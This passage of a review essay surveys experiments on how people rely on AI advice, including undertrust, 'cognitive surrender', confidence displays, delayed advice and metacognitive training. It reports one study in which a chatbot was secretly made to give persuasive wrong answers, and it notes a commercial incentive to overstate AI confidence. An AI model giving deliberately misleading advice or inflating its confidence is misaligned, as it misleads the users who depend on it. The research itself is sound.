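The estimated β was 0.285, so workers gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Yet when GPT-4o disagreed with them, they followed it 70% of the time. Both can be true because GPT-4o was usually a very strong adviser. If it gets a question right in 98% of attempts, a β of 0.285 gives its answer as much weight as that of an adviser who is right 75% of the time, so a worker who is less than 75% sure would still switch.

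When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed its answer 70% of the time, which was too seldom. A simulated rule that chose the answer more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. Always accepting GPT-4o's answer would have given an accuracy of 88.4%.

The researchers call this "undertrust", which may be too harsh. They calculated the AI's chance of being right on each question by running it up to 50 times. Workers saw only one conversation and could not know whether GPT-4o would give the same answer 49 times out of 50 or only 26, so some of their caution may have been reasonable.

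With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question, while workers could also read what Llama had written. They evidently noticed some bad reasoning, which suggests that people can judge advice better when they see more than just the answer.

Correlation neglect had little chance to matter in this dataset. The researchers estimated that workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. With a β of 0.285, the model predicts harm only when this overlap exceeds 86%. The data are inconsistent with workers ignoring the overlap completely, but are too imprecise to show how well they allowed for it. A radiologist and an AI who read the same image probably share far more evidence, but the researchers did not test such a case.

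### "Cognitive surrender"

In other experiments, people accepted far too much AI advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

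In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o next to each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on a random half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short justification, on the other half. Those with the chatbot chose to consult it on just over half the puzzles.

| | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
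|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, if they consulted it | – | 93% | 80% |
| Correct answers, whether or not they consulted it | 46% | 71% | 32% |

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out one's own. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, to help with one's reasoning.

Shaw and Nave's 80% figure measures something different from Berger and colleagues' finding that people accept only 20% of wrong advice. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person had already disagreed with the AI. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, and their chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are most likely to think of by themselves, so many participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway.

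Their figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose that, on the puzzles where people consulted the AI, they would otherwise have got 46% right, like the group without it. When the AI was wrong, at most 20% of these answers were right, because people followed it in the other 80%. The AI therefore cost them at least 56% of the correct answers they would have given. When it was right, at least 93% of the answers were right, so it corrected at least 87% of their mistakes. (The same arithmetic shows that people were right about 45% of the time on puzzles where they did not consult the AI, so the assumption is reasonable.)

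The participants accepted correct advice 87% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.6. They leaned towards accepting about as strongly as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets leaned towards rejecting, and they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. "Surrender" describes this bias well, but it understates how often people caught the AI's mistakes.

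People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average and those without it at 65%, but the chatbot raised overall accuracy by only about 5 points. For each extra puzzle the chatbot got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on average, while their confidence fell by only about 1 point, which could have been chance. Participants gave one confidence rating for the whole test, so the experiment cannot show how well they could tell which particular answers were wrong.

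Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Dolan (2026) writes in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people who enjoy thinking hard also rejected more of the wrong answers. In the first experiment, however, these people got more puzzles right when the AI was wrong but were not reliably more likely to reject its answer once they had consulted it, so much of their advantage may have come from consulting it less.

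In a further experiment that Dolan reports, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy overall, but people continued to rely heavily on the chatbot. In another experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback alone might have been enough, since it revealed that the chatbot made mistakes.

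### Asking for advice on open-ended tasks

Many people use AI for work that has no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 participants chose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

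People asked for the AI's plan more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. This fits the old idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence, which Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment with factory products did not support. Unlike in that experiment, participants here rated their confidence before each event rather than once per block of decisions, and they chose whether to look at advice rather than whether to accept it.

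In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's plan or not, and those who saw it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. These changes could have opposite effects on whether people later ask for help, since confidence in the AI encourages it and self-confidence discourages it.

Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the plans wrote more detailed answers but often failed to notice the missing step, so their added confidence was not a sign of careful checking. The $10 prize for the most complete plan for each event may have contributed to this, because copying a long text can easily make an answer look complete.

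### What pushes people towards accepting or rejecting

The same people may favor AI advice in some circumstances and their own judgment in others. Comparing experiments can suggest why, but it can't establish the reasons, because the experiments differ in many ways at once.

Reliance on AI may differ between studies because only some require people to answer before seeing its advice. Shaw and Nave's participants, who leaned strongly towards accepting advice, could consult the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. Zonca and colleagues' participants always answered first and gave advice too little weight. Dolan reports that Shaw recommends forming one's own answer before turning to AI. But the workers in ChatBench also answered first, and they still followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Within single experiments, answering first has had a modest effect. Pesapane's radiologists, for example,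 followed altered advice almost equally often whether or not they answered first.

Choosing to ask for help may matter more. People who open a chat window have often already decided they want an answer, so a high rate of following among them is weak evidence of how they would treat advice they didn't ask for. Shaw and Nave's participants worked alone on nearly half the puzzles. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, having it available lowered accuracy from 46% to 32%, a serious loss, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

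People probably accept more advice when a task is harder, but the increase is smaller than it should be. In *Leaving money on the table*, people used the aid less efficiently on harder tasks because they relied on it too little. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment also made the puzzles harder, but those participants were already accepting most of the chatbot's advice.

Rewards for accuracy seem to make people more careful with chatbots. Rejections of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% with rewards, and paying participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' "I don't know" experiments made them consult the AI a little less often. But rewards don't remove bias in either direction. Zonca and colleagues paid for accuracy and gave feedback on every trial, and their participants still favoured their own judgement.

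The kind of AI also matters, though it is hard to say which feature is responsible. The experiments in which people accepted much of the AI's advice mostly used chatbots, which were already familiar to many people and gave reasons for their answers. Reasons alone may not explain the difference, because Berger and colleagues found that explaining an AI's advice did not consistently change either discrimination or bias. Workers in ChatBench treated GPT-4o and Llama nearly the same, although GPT-4o was right 88% of the time and Llama 79%.

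A tendency to accept AI advice can also be justified. When ChatBench workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they usually followed it, and they would have done better to follow it nearly every time. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a similar chatbot and did worse as a result, because the researchers had made it wrong half the time. Participants who had learned from ordinary use that chatbots answer such questions well had no warning that this one would be different.

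## Whether continuous information about the AI reduces over-reliance

A recommendation alone doesn't show whether the AI is almost certain or close to guessing. "Continuous information" covers two kinds of information that can be added to it. One is a graded value for each case, such as a confidence score from 0 to 100 or a label of high, medium or low. The other is information that stays in view or updates throughout the task, such as a running chart of how often the AI has been right.

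A running accuracy figure barely changes from one case to the next, so it can help a person decide how readily to accept the AI's advice in general, but it can't help them decide which advice to doubt. A confidence score that varies with each case could help with both if the AI is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### The switch-point

*Beyond Accuracy*, by ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, calculates how much a graded confidence score could help someone who used it perfectly. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right on any case. One AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The person does best by accepting all its answers, which gets 70 right. Another AI is right in only 60 cases. It reports high confidence in 50 cases and gets 48 of them right, and low confidence in the other 50 and gets 12 right. The person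 accepts the high-confidence answers, which gets 48 right, and uses their own judgment for the rest, which gets 30 right on average. The total is 78, so the less accurate AI is more useful to this person.

On a finer scale, the person has to know how confident the AI must be before they should accept its answer. Li and Steyvers call this the switch-point, the AI confidence at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right. Above it, the person should accept the AI's answer, and below it they should keep their own. If an overconfident AI is right on only 60% of the answers it scores at 80, then the switch-point for someone who is right 60% of the time is 80, not 60.

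If the AI's scores follow bell curves once converted to log-odds, the best accuracy the pair can reach is:

p × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (log-odds of p − log-odds of a) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Here p is the person's chance of being right, a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. The AI's type 2 AUC is Φ(d ÷ √2). The AI's confidence is below the switch-point for a share Φ(r) of its correct answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones. The first half of the formula counts the cases where the person keeps their own answer and is right, and the second half counts the AI's correct answers that the person accepts.

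The formula does not depend on the person's metacognitive sensitivity, though a longer version of the model covers people whose confidence varies. Someone who is equally sure of every answer can still gain from the AI's confidence, as long as they know how often they are right on average. But someone who is only guessing should accept every recommendation, and only the AI's accuracy matters.

The model assumes that people are perfectly calibrated, know exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and always pick the better answer. Li and Steyvers therefore treat its results as an upper limit. The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is confident or not. But a blurry scan may be hard for both the AI and the doctor to read, and a low confidence score would then lead her to rely on her own judgment when it is least accurate.

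### Five artificial assistants

To test the model, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and pick the most common of four colours. Participants rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer with its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each group's accuracy before advice.

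| AI's accuracy | AI's type 2 AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped them more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time. People also came close to matching the formula, but that is a lenient standard because it ignores whatever they knew about which of their own answers were weak. Zonca and colleagues' participants fell well short of a stricter standard and did not make full use of an adviser's traits even when they knew them.

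The gain was small in the middle of the range, where an AUC of 0.76 added only about two points over uninformative confidence. Developers may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence, since Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC across 102 versions of older language models on a reading test.

The results measure accuracy, not over-reliance directly, but they put an upper limit on over-reliance. An AI with 66% accuracy makes 34 mistakes in 100 cases. People who got 78 cases right made only 22 mistakes, so they must have avoided at least 12 of the AI's. For the group whose AI had uninformative confidence, the same calculation gives a minimum of only one.

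All five groups saw a score, so the experiment compares good scores with bad ones and cannot show whether a score is better than none. Participants also had 100 chances to learn what the scores meant, which few users of real systems get.

### High, medium and low

People respond to confidence labels even when the labels are nearly worthless. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right half the time, while people working alone in a pilot were right about 26% of the time.

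Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Of the 20 labels, eight were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated and five showed medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with calibrated labels but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels. A single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated in the usual sense, and this difference between labels is closer to metacognitive sensitivity, as the researchers acknowledge.

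The gap between 20 and 2 does not measure the benefit of a well-calibrated AI. Everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together, and anyone who accepts confident advice and ignores the rest will do well when the labels point the right way and badly when they don't. What the experiment does show is how strongly the labels affected people. The paper reports this as odds, which convert to these percentages:

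| AI's label | AI right, person wrong at first: person ended up right | AI wrong, person right at first: person ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

People gave up almost a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong with high confidence, and far fewer when it was wrong with low confidence. The low-confidence label reduced over-reliance, but people rejected nearly all the advice that carried it, right or wrong, so the share of their mistakes that the AI corrected also fell, from 65% to 14%.

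Some of these differences may come from the puzzles, because each puzzle had the same label for everyone and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. The experiment also had no condition without labels.

Participants rated confident advice as more useful than advice with a low-confidence label (2.5 versus 1.9 on a four-point scale). This preference gives developers a commercial reason to make an AI sound confident. Fregosi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate. This could happen if people otherwise gave too little weight to a good AI's advice, but the same overstatement would make a bad AI more harmful.

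### Showing the score or hiding it

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested this more directly by showing the AI's confidence to some people and hiding it from others. The 135 participants sorted 192 noisy images into 16 categories. Some saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw all its candidate answers in shades of green, darker for higher confidence. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better.

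With the best AI, showing its confidence reduced the odds that people switched answers by 30% and raised the odds that their final answer was right by 14%. Because this AI was better than the participants, switching less often at random would have made them less accurate, so they probably became more selective about when to switch. With the worst AI, showing confidence raised the odds of switching by 56% and lowered the odds of a right final answer by 23%. The researchers suspect that this AI's confidence scores were also the most misleading. With the middle AI, people switched more when they saw its confidence but did no better or worse.

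Each combination of AI and display had only 20 to 24 people, so a few unusual participants could explain part of these effects. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which might have helped or confused people regardless of confidence.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no overall benefit from showing a system's confidence. In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated system that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the advice also came with a label, "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew that the labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, and the labels were accurate. Students with and without the labels accepted almost the same share of correct advice (89% and 88%) and of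 wrong advice (28% and 27%).

Yet students who had the labels did use them. They accepted 91% of correct advice when the Recommender was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. For wrong advice, the figures were 36% and 26%. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′) was about the same for both labels, but they were more inclined to accept advice when the Recommender was highly confident (c = −0.53) than when it was somewhat confident (c = −0.23).

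The students were right to lean further towards accepting advice that was more likely to be correct, and the formula for the best c gives how far they should have leaned. For somewhat confident advice, the best value was about −0.22, almost the same as the students' own. For highly confident advice, it was about −1.2, so the students were much too cautious. Only 5 in 50 of the highly confident recommendations were wrong, so the students should have accepted nearly all of them, including more than half of the wrong ones. Ideal use of the labels would therefore have slightly increased over-reliance while raising accuracy.

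The students also had little to gain from the advice. They had been right on about 83% of practice missions without help, a higher rate than the Recommender's. Accepting all highly confident advice and otherwise working alone would have raised their accuracy by only three or four percentage points.

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the Recommender's reasoning students could see. The fuller display showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so students could notice if it had left one out. This raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, almost entirely because students accepted more of the correct advice (91% instead of 86%). They still accepted 27% of the wrong advice, compared with 28% when they saw less. The fuller display therefore reduced under-reliance but barely changed over-reliance.

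### When a coarser signal works better

A graded score can even be worse than a plain yes or no. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, to approve or deny applications from a real lender's records. An AI had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one.

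| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

When the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, approval is the better bet, but a wary specialist who sees that score may refuse. If the display shows only that the score is above 50, the specialist cannot distinguish this applicant from one with a score of 95 and will probably approve both. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cutoff is roughly the point at which someone with only the AI's score would change their decision. Cutoffs of 30 and 70 did not help. Specialists were also about 7% faster with the cutoff at 50 than with the full score, and more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal, or no AI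 at all, to the full score.

When approving a bad loan and refusing a good one count equally, telling people whether the score is above 50 amounts to giving them a recommendation. So this experiment compares a bare recommendation with a graded score. People made the right decision more often with the recommendation, by four percentage points, or three after adjusting for which applications they saw. The conditions favoured that result, because the AI had all the information that the specialists had and their judgment added nothing to it. Always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, so the full score could only give people more reasons to depart from it. Showing only the recommendation seems to have helped by making specialists override the AI less, not by helping them catch its mistakes. A doctor who knows things about a patient that the AI doesn't would lose useful information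 if she couldn't see whether the AI's score was 55% or 95%.

In research on alarms, by contrast, operators did better with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", than with two, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. For example, if a two-level alarm sounds 100 times and 40 of the alerts are real, the operator can't tell which 40. A three-level alarm might split the same alerts into 30 red ones, 27 of them real, and 70 amber ones, 13 of them real. The operator could then act on red at once and check amber when there is time.

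The extra level helps here because it separates alerts that call for different responses. A loan specialist has only two options, so a two-level signal is enough if the threshold is in the right place. This may also be why very fine scales have helped less than hoped. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, which Tatasciore and colleagues review, people decided whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that reported its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these formats improved their use of the aid.

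The same review describes a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Some pilots had a graph of the aid's confidence in its advice, updated with each case, so the information was continuous in both senses. Pilots with the graph followed wrong advice less than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But a common strategy among those with the graph was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

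### Changing when the advice appears

If people accept wrong advice because they see it before thinking about the case, delaying the advice might help more than adding a score. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

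In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on only 27% of the pairs where they had to press a key. When they asked, they tended to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Without the advice, they avoided the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the advice appeared immediately or on request.

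In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's advice on pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, they also saw a score for how similar the faces were, and for the other half they saw the score only if they asked. They asked for it on 20% of the pairs where the advice was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But after asking, they were more likely to reject correct advice, and they did not clearly do better when the advice was wrong. Three earlier studies also found that similarity scores did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice.

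Similarity is an awkward measure of confidence. The AI reported a match if the score was above 60%, so 20% meant a clear mismatch and 58% meant a near-tie. To judge how doubtful the AI's answer was, people had to work out how far the score was from 60%.

In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without advice, some with immediate advice, and some with advice that appeared only if their first answer differed from the AI's. Delayed advice seemed to cut over-reliance by more than half, from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. But these figures leave out cases in which a person's first answer matched the AI's mistake. In those cases, no advice appeared to prompt a second look.

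Counting them reverses the result. People ended up agreeing with 28% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw the advice immediately and 38% when it was delayed. When the AI was right, 4% of final answers were wrong with delayed advice and 6% with immediate advice. Total accuracy was 93.2% with delayed advice and 92.3% with immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the delayed advice appeared, people judged it well, accepting 59% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice. This gap was much wider than in Berger and colleagues' datasets. People were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

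### Information that stays in view

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment that included both senses of continuous information. In it, 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of extra support. One group of 18 saw the AI's confidence in each answer alongside their own, and another 18 saw a chart of how they and the AI had performed over time. Accuracy improved clearly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004) and less clearly in the group that saw the chart (p = 0.092).

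With groups this small, the two p-values are poor evidence that confidence levels work better than charts. Participants clearly needed some kind of support, though, because the AI influenced them about as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right. Across the experiment, after seeing the AI's suggestions, they gave up 94 of their 203 correct initial answers (46%) when the AI was wrong and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong initial answers (42%) when it was right.

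People can adjust to an AI's overall reliability when they see the results as they go. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid tracked its reliability, but the trust they reported did not differ between the two groups. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that, in a related experiment with immediate feedback, trust fell whether the aid's reliability was rising or falling. Users' reported trust may therefore reveal little about whether they are relying on a system sensibly.

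In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were shown the right answer after each round and learned within a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The researchers caution that people acting on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for such feedback.

An on-screen reliability figure could replace feedback, but people may believe it even if it is wrong. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed the AI more when they were led to think it was highly accurate and less when they were led to think it wasn't, although its actual accuracy stayed the same.

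Other displays continuously show facts about the task rather than the AI. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people who could see the information about their surroundings that the AI was using relied on the AI less when it was wrong and performed better, while their trust in it did not change. They could check the AI's advice against this information, which they could not do with a reliability figure.

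Such displays cannot help with facts the system lacks. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes pilots who had to divert a flight, some of whom received hints throughout the decision but no recommendation. In one scenario, they needed to avoid Hanover because of heavy traffic, which the system did not take into account. Pilots with continuous hints were an estimated four times as likely as unaided pilots to choose Hanover without considering traffic, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the hints made this mistake less likely. The system also highlighted slightly wet runways in red, which could sway pilots even though it recommended nothing.

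### When the AI shows no confidence

When an AI gives no confidence score, people tend to infer one. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. Participants watched a person or an AI make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and then guessed how confident that person or AI had been. They thought an AI was more confident than a person, even when the two behaved identically.

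The difference also appeared with general knowledge questions but was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed participants' beliefs about each party's ability and concluded that these prior beliefs caused the illusion.

HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants also thought the other party was more confident when it answered quickly. Similarly, *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites research by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less. People expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they take a delay as a sign of trouble. By contrast, they often value a poem or painting more if they hear that it took a long time to make.

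An AI's speed can be a misleading sign of its certainty. A chatbot may be slow because its servers are busy or its answer is long. Colombatto and Fleming drew the response times at random in two of their experiments, so speed carried no information.

When an AI's confidence is hidden, people may assume it is more confident than it is, especially if it answers at once. An accurate low confidence score could correct that impression. Experiments that only compare accurate scores with inaccurate ones would miss this benefit.

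### Less over-reliance or less reliance

Almost any sign of doubt from an AI will seem to help if researchers measure only over-reliance. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestions. Those people may also have accepted fewer correct ones.

A graded score for each case can reduce over-reliance without an equal increase in rejected good advice, but only if the score is informative and people know what it means. The best evidence is Li and Steyvers's experiment and the result for the most accurate AI in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' study. Participants in both received feedback after every answer. When the labels were poor, as in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, a low label mostly lowered acceptance in general. Information that stays in view can bring overall reliance closer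 to the right level, but there is little evidence that it helps people identify individual mistakes unless it also lets them check the answer.

A low confidence score alone does not justify rejecting advice. If an AI is right about 60% of its low-confidence answers and the person would be right about only 50% of the same cases, the person should accept the AI's answers. The pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice overlooked this possibility. A display could avoid the problem by comparing the AI's chance of being right with the person's, but that requires good estimates of both.

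Evidence that people can check may help where a score does not. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people checking facts in cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, which a system might send to a human reviewer. One form of help raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help). The researchers think its search results and evidence may have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Other forms of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

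People cannot always check the extra detail, though. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seeing that the AI's two assessments agreed swayed people, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the AI's reliability.

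## Whether self-knowledge can be trained or supported

A better display can show reviewers more about the AI, but not which of their own answers are good, so an employer might want to improve that self-knowledge directly. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, calibration in AI systems is usually easier to correct than sensitivity. Experiments suggest the same is true of people.

### Training people to rate their confidence

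The most encouraging result comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Over ten online sessions, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the eight middle sessions, 29 of them earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, while the other 32 earned points for coping with harder images. The software kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

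Calibration improved in the group that earned points for confidence, even on a memory task they had not practised. Their M-ratio also rose compared with the other group's, but it was unclear whether this carried over to the memory task. Because the difficulty adjustments held skill steady, a real rise in the M-ratio would mean that sensitivity had also improved.

The calibration gain is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because higher confidence alone can raise the score. Carpenter and colleagues scored calibration as 1 minus the Brier score, treating the four confidence ratings as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 by always answering 2 and 0.81 by always answering 3, though the ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained group did become much more confident, and the change came in the first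 session with points.

The M-ratio is supposed to be harder to raise through a general increase in confidence. In simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, such an increase lowered the M-ratio, so they concluded that the training had worked. But when Rahnev recoded real confidence ratings as higher, the M-ratio rose slightly.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, found two other problems. Participants earned no points for their confidence in the opening session, so the rewards themselves could have changed how they used the scale. The meaning of the scale also changed. At first, the lowest rating naturally meant a guess, which is right half the time, but the points system treated it as certainty of being wrong. When Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the trained group had gained its advantage by the first session with points. From then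 until the final session, it did not clearly improve more than the other group. (One analysis, of the trend across all eight training sessions, leaned slightly towards a training effect.)

They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a consistent scale. The M-ratio did not rise compared with the original control group's, and the data were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one. They had planned to recruit until the evidence reached a set strength, which happened after 18 people. Because the sample was small and they recruited no new control group, the result casts doubt on the original claim but doesn't show that training can't work.

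*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested simpler feedback in a much larger experiment. In it, 443 people judged whether a grid held more Xs or Os, and about half of them learned after each answer whether they had been right. After 330 answers, metacognitive sensitivity was no higher with feedback than without it (a meta-d′ of 1.23 against 1.33). Another 60 people gave 3,500 answers each over seven days, and feedback again made no difference to sensitivity.

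Feedback did reduce people's bias towards one letter or the other. It also improved calibration in a limited sense, because people who were better at the task became more confident than those who were worse, whereas average confidence was unrelated to skill without feedback. Both benefits disappeared when the same people did a nearly identical task with red and blue circles and no feedback. A reviewer who has learned to correct a bias on one kind of case may therefore need new feedback for another kind.

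Haddara and Rahnev's result does not directly conflict with Carpenter and colleagues', because the first study told participants whether their answers were right, while the second awarded points for the ratings themselves. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* also provides some positive evidence from a different task. Two groups of 34 people practised reproducing the direction of moving dots over three sessions and, according to the paper's title, became more sensitive to their own uncertainty.

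Training people in the task itself may raise their AUC more dependably. In Haddara and Rahnev's experiment, people got better at telling the grids apart over seven days, with or without feedback. Greater skill normally makes confidence more informative. Carpenter and colleagues' experiment could not have shown this benefit, because the task became harder whenever people improved.

### Correcting overconfidence

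Overconfident people gave too little weight to advice in Zonca and colleagues' experiments, so correcting overconfidence could help even if sensitivity stays the same. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues compared three ways to correct it. One asked people to think the opposite of what they had concluded, and another had them treat their confidence as a bet. The third showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy, both during a set of 20 questions and in a summary at the end. The summary was included because people might otherwise remember only their latest ratings.

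Cau and Spano (2025) write in *Beyond Awareness* that such methods can improve calibration and the joint performance of people and AI, but do not fully solve over-reliance. Their own two studies were less encouraging. In the first, 128 people answered 20 questions about other people's incomes without AI. Participants learned whether each answer was right and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About 91% were labelled overconfident, and only one person was labelled underconfident. With only 20 questions, luck can easily move someone's accuracy by ten percentage points, so some of these labels may be wrong.

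In the second study, 159 people did the same exercise and then answered 20 more questions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's advice after giving their own answer, and some received AI support tailored to whether they had been over- or underconfident. People who worked alone became neither more accurate nor better calibrated after the exercise. Everyone had received the feedback, though, so the study had no untreated group, and any benefit early in the exercise would be hard to detect.

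Both kinds of AI support raised accuracy, but only people who answered before seeing the advice were better calibrated than the group without AI. Cau and Spano measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They attribute the improvement to people copying the AI's answers and moving their confidence towards its scores.

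If an AI reports 80% confidence and a person adopts both its answer and its confidence, the person's rating will be about as well calibrated as the AI's, but it won't help them catch the AI's mistakes because it is no longer a separate opinion. Cau and Spano's results therefore show a change in calibration and a stronger tendency to accept advice, not a gain in sensitivity. They also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence continued to follow the AI's after the AI was removed.

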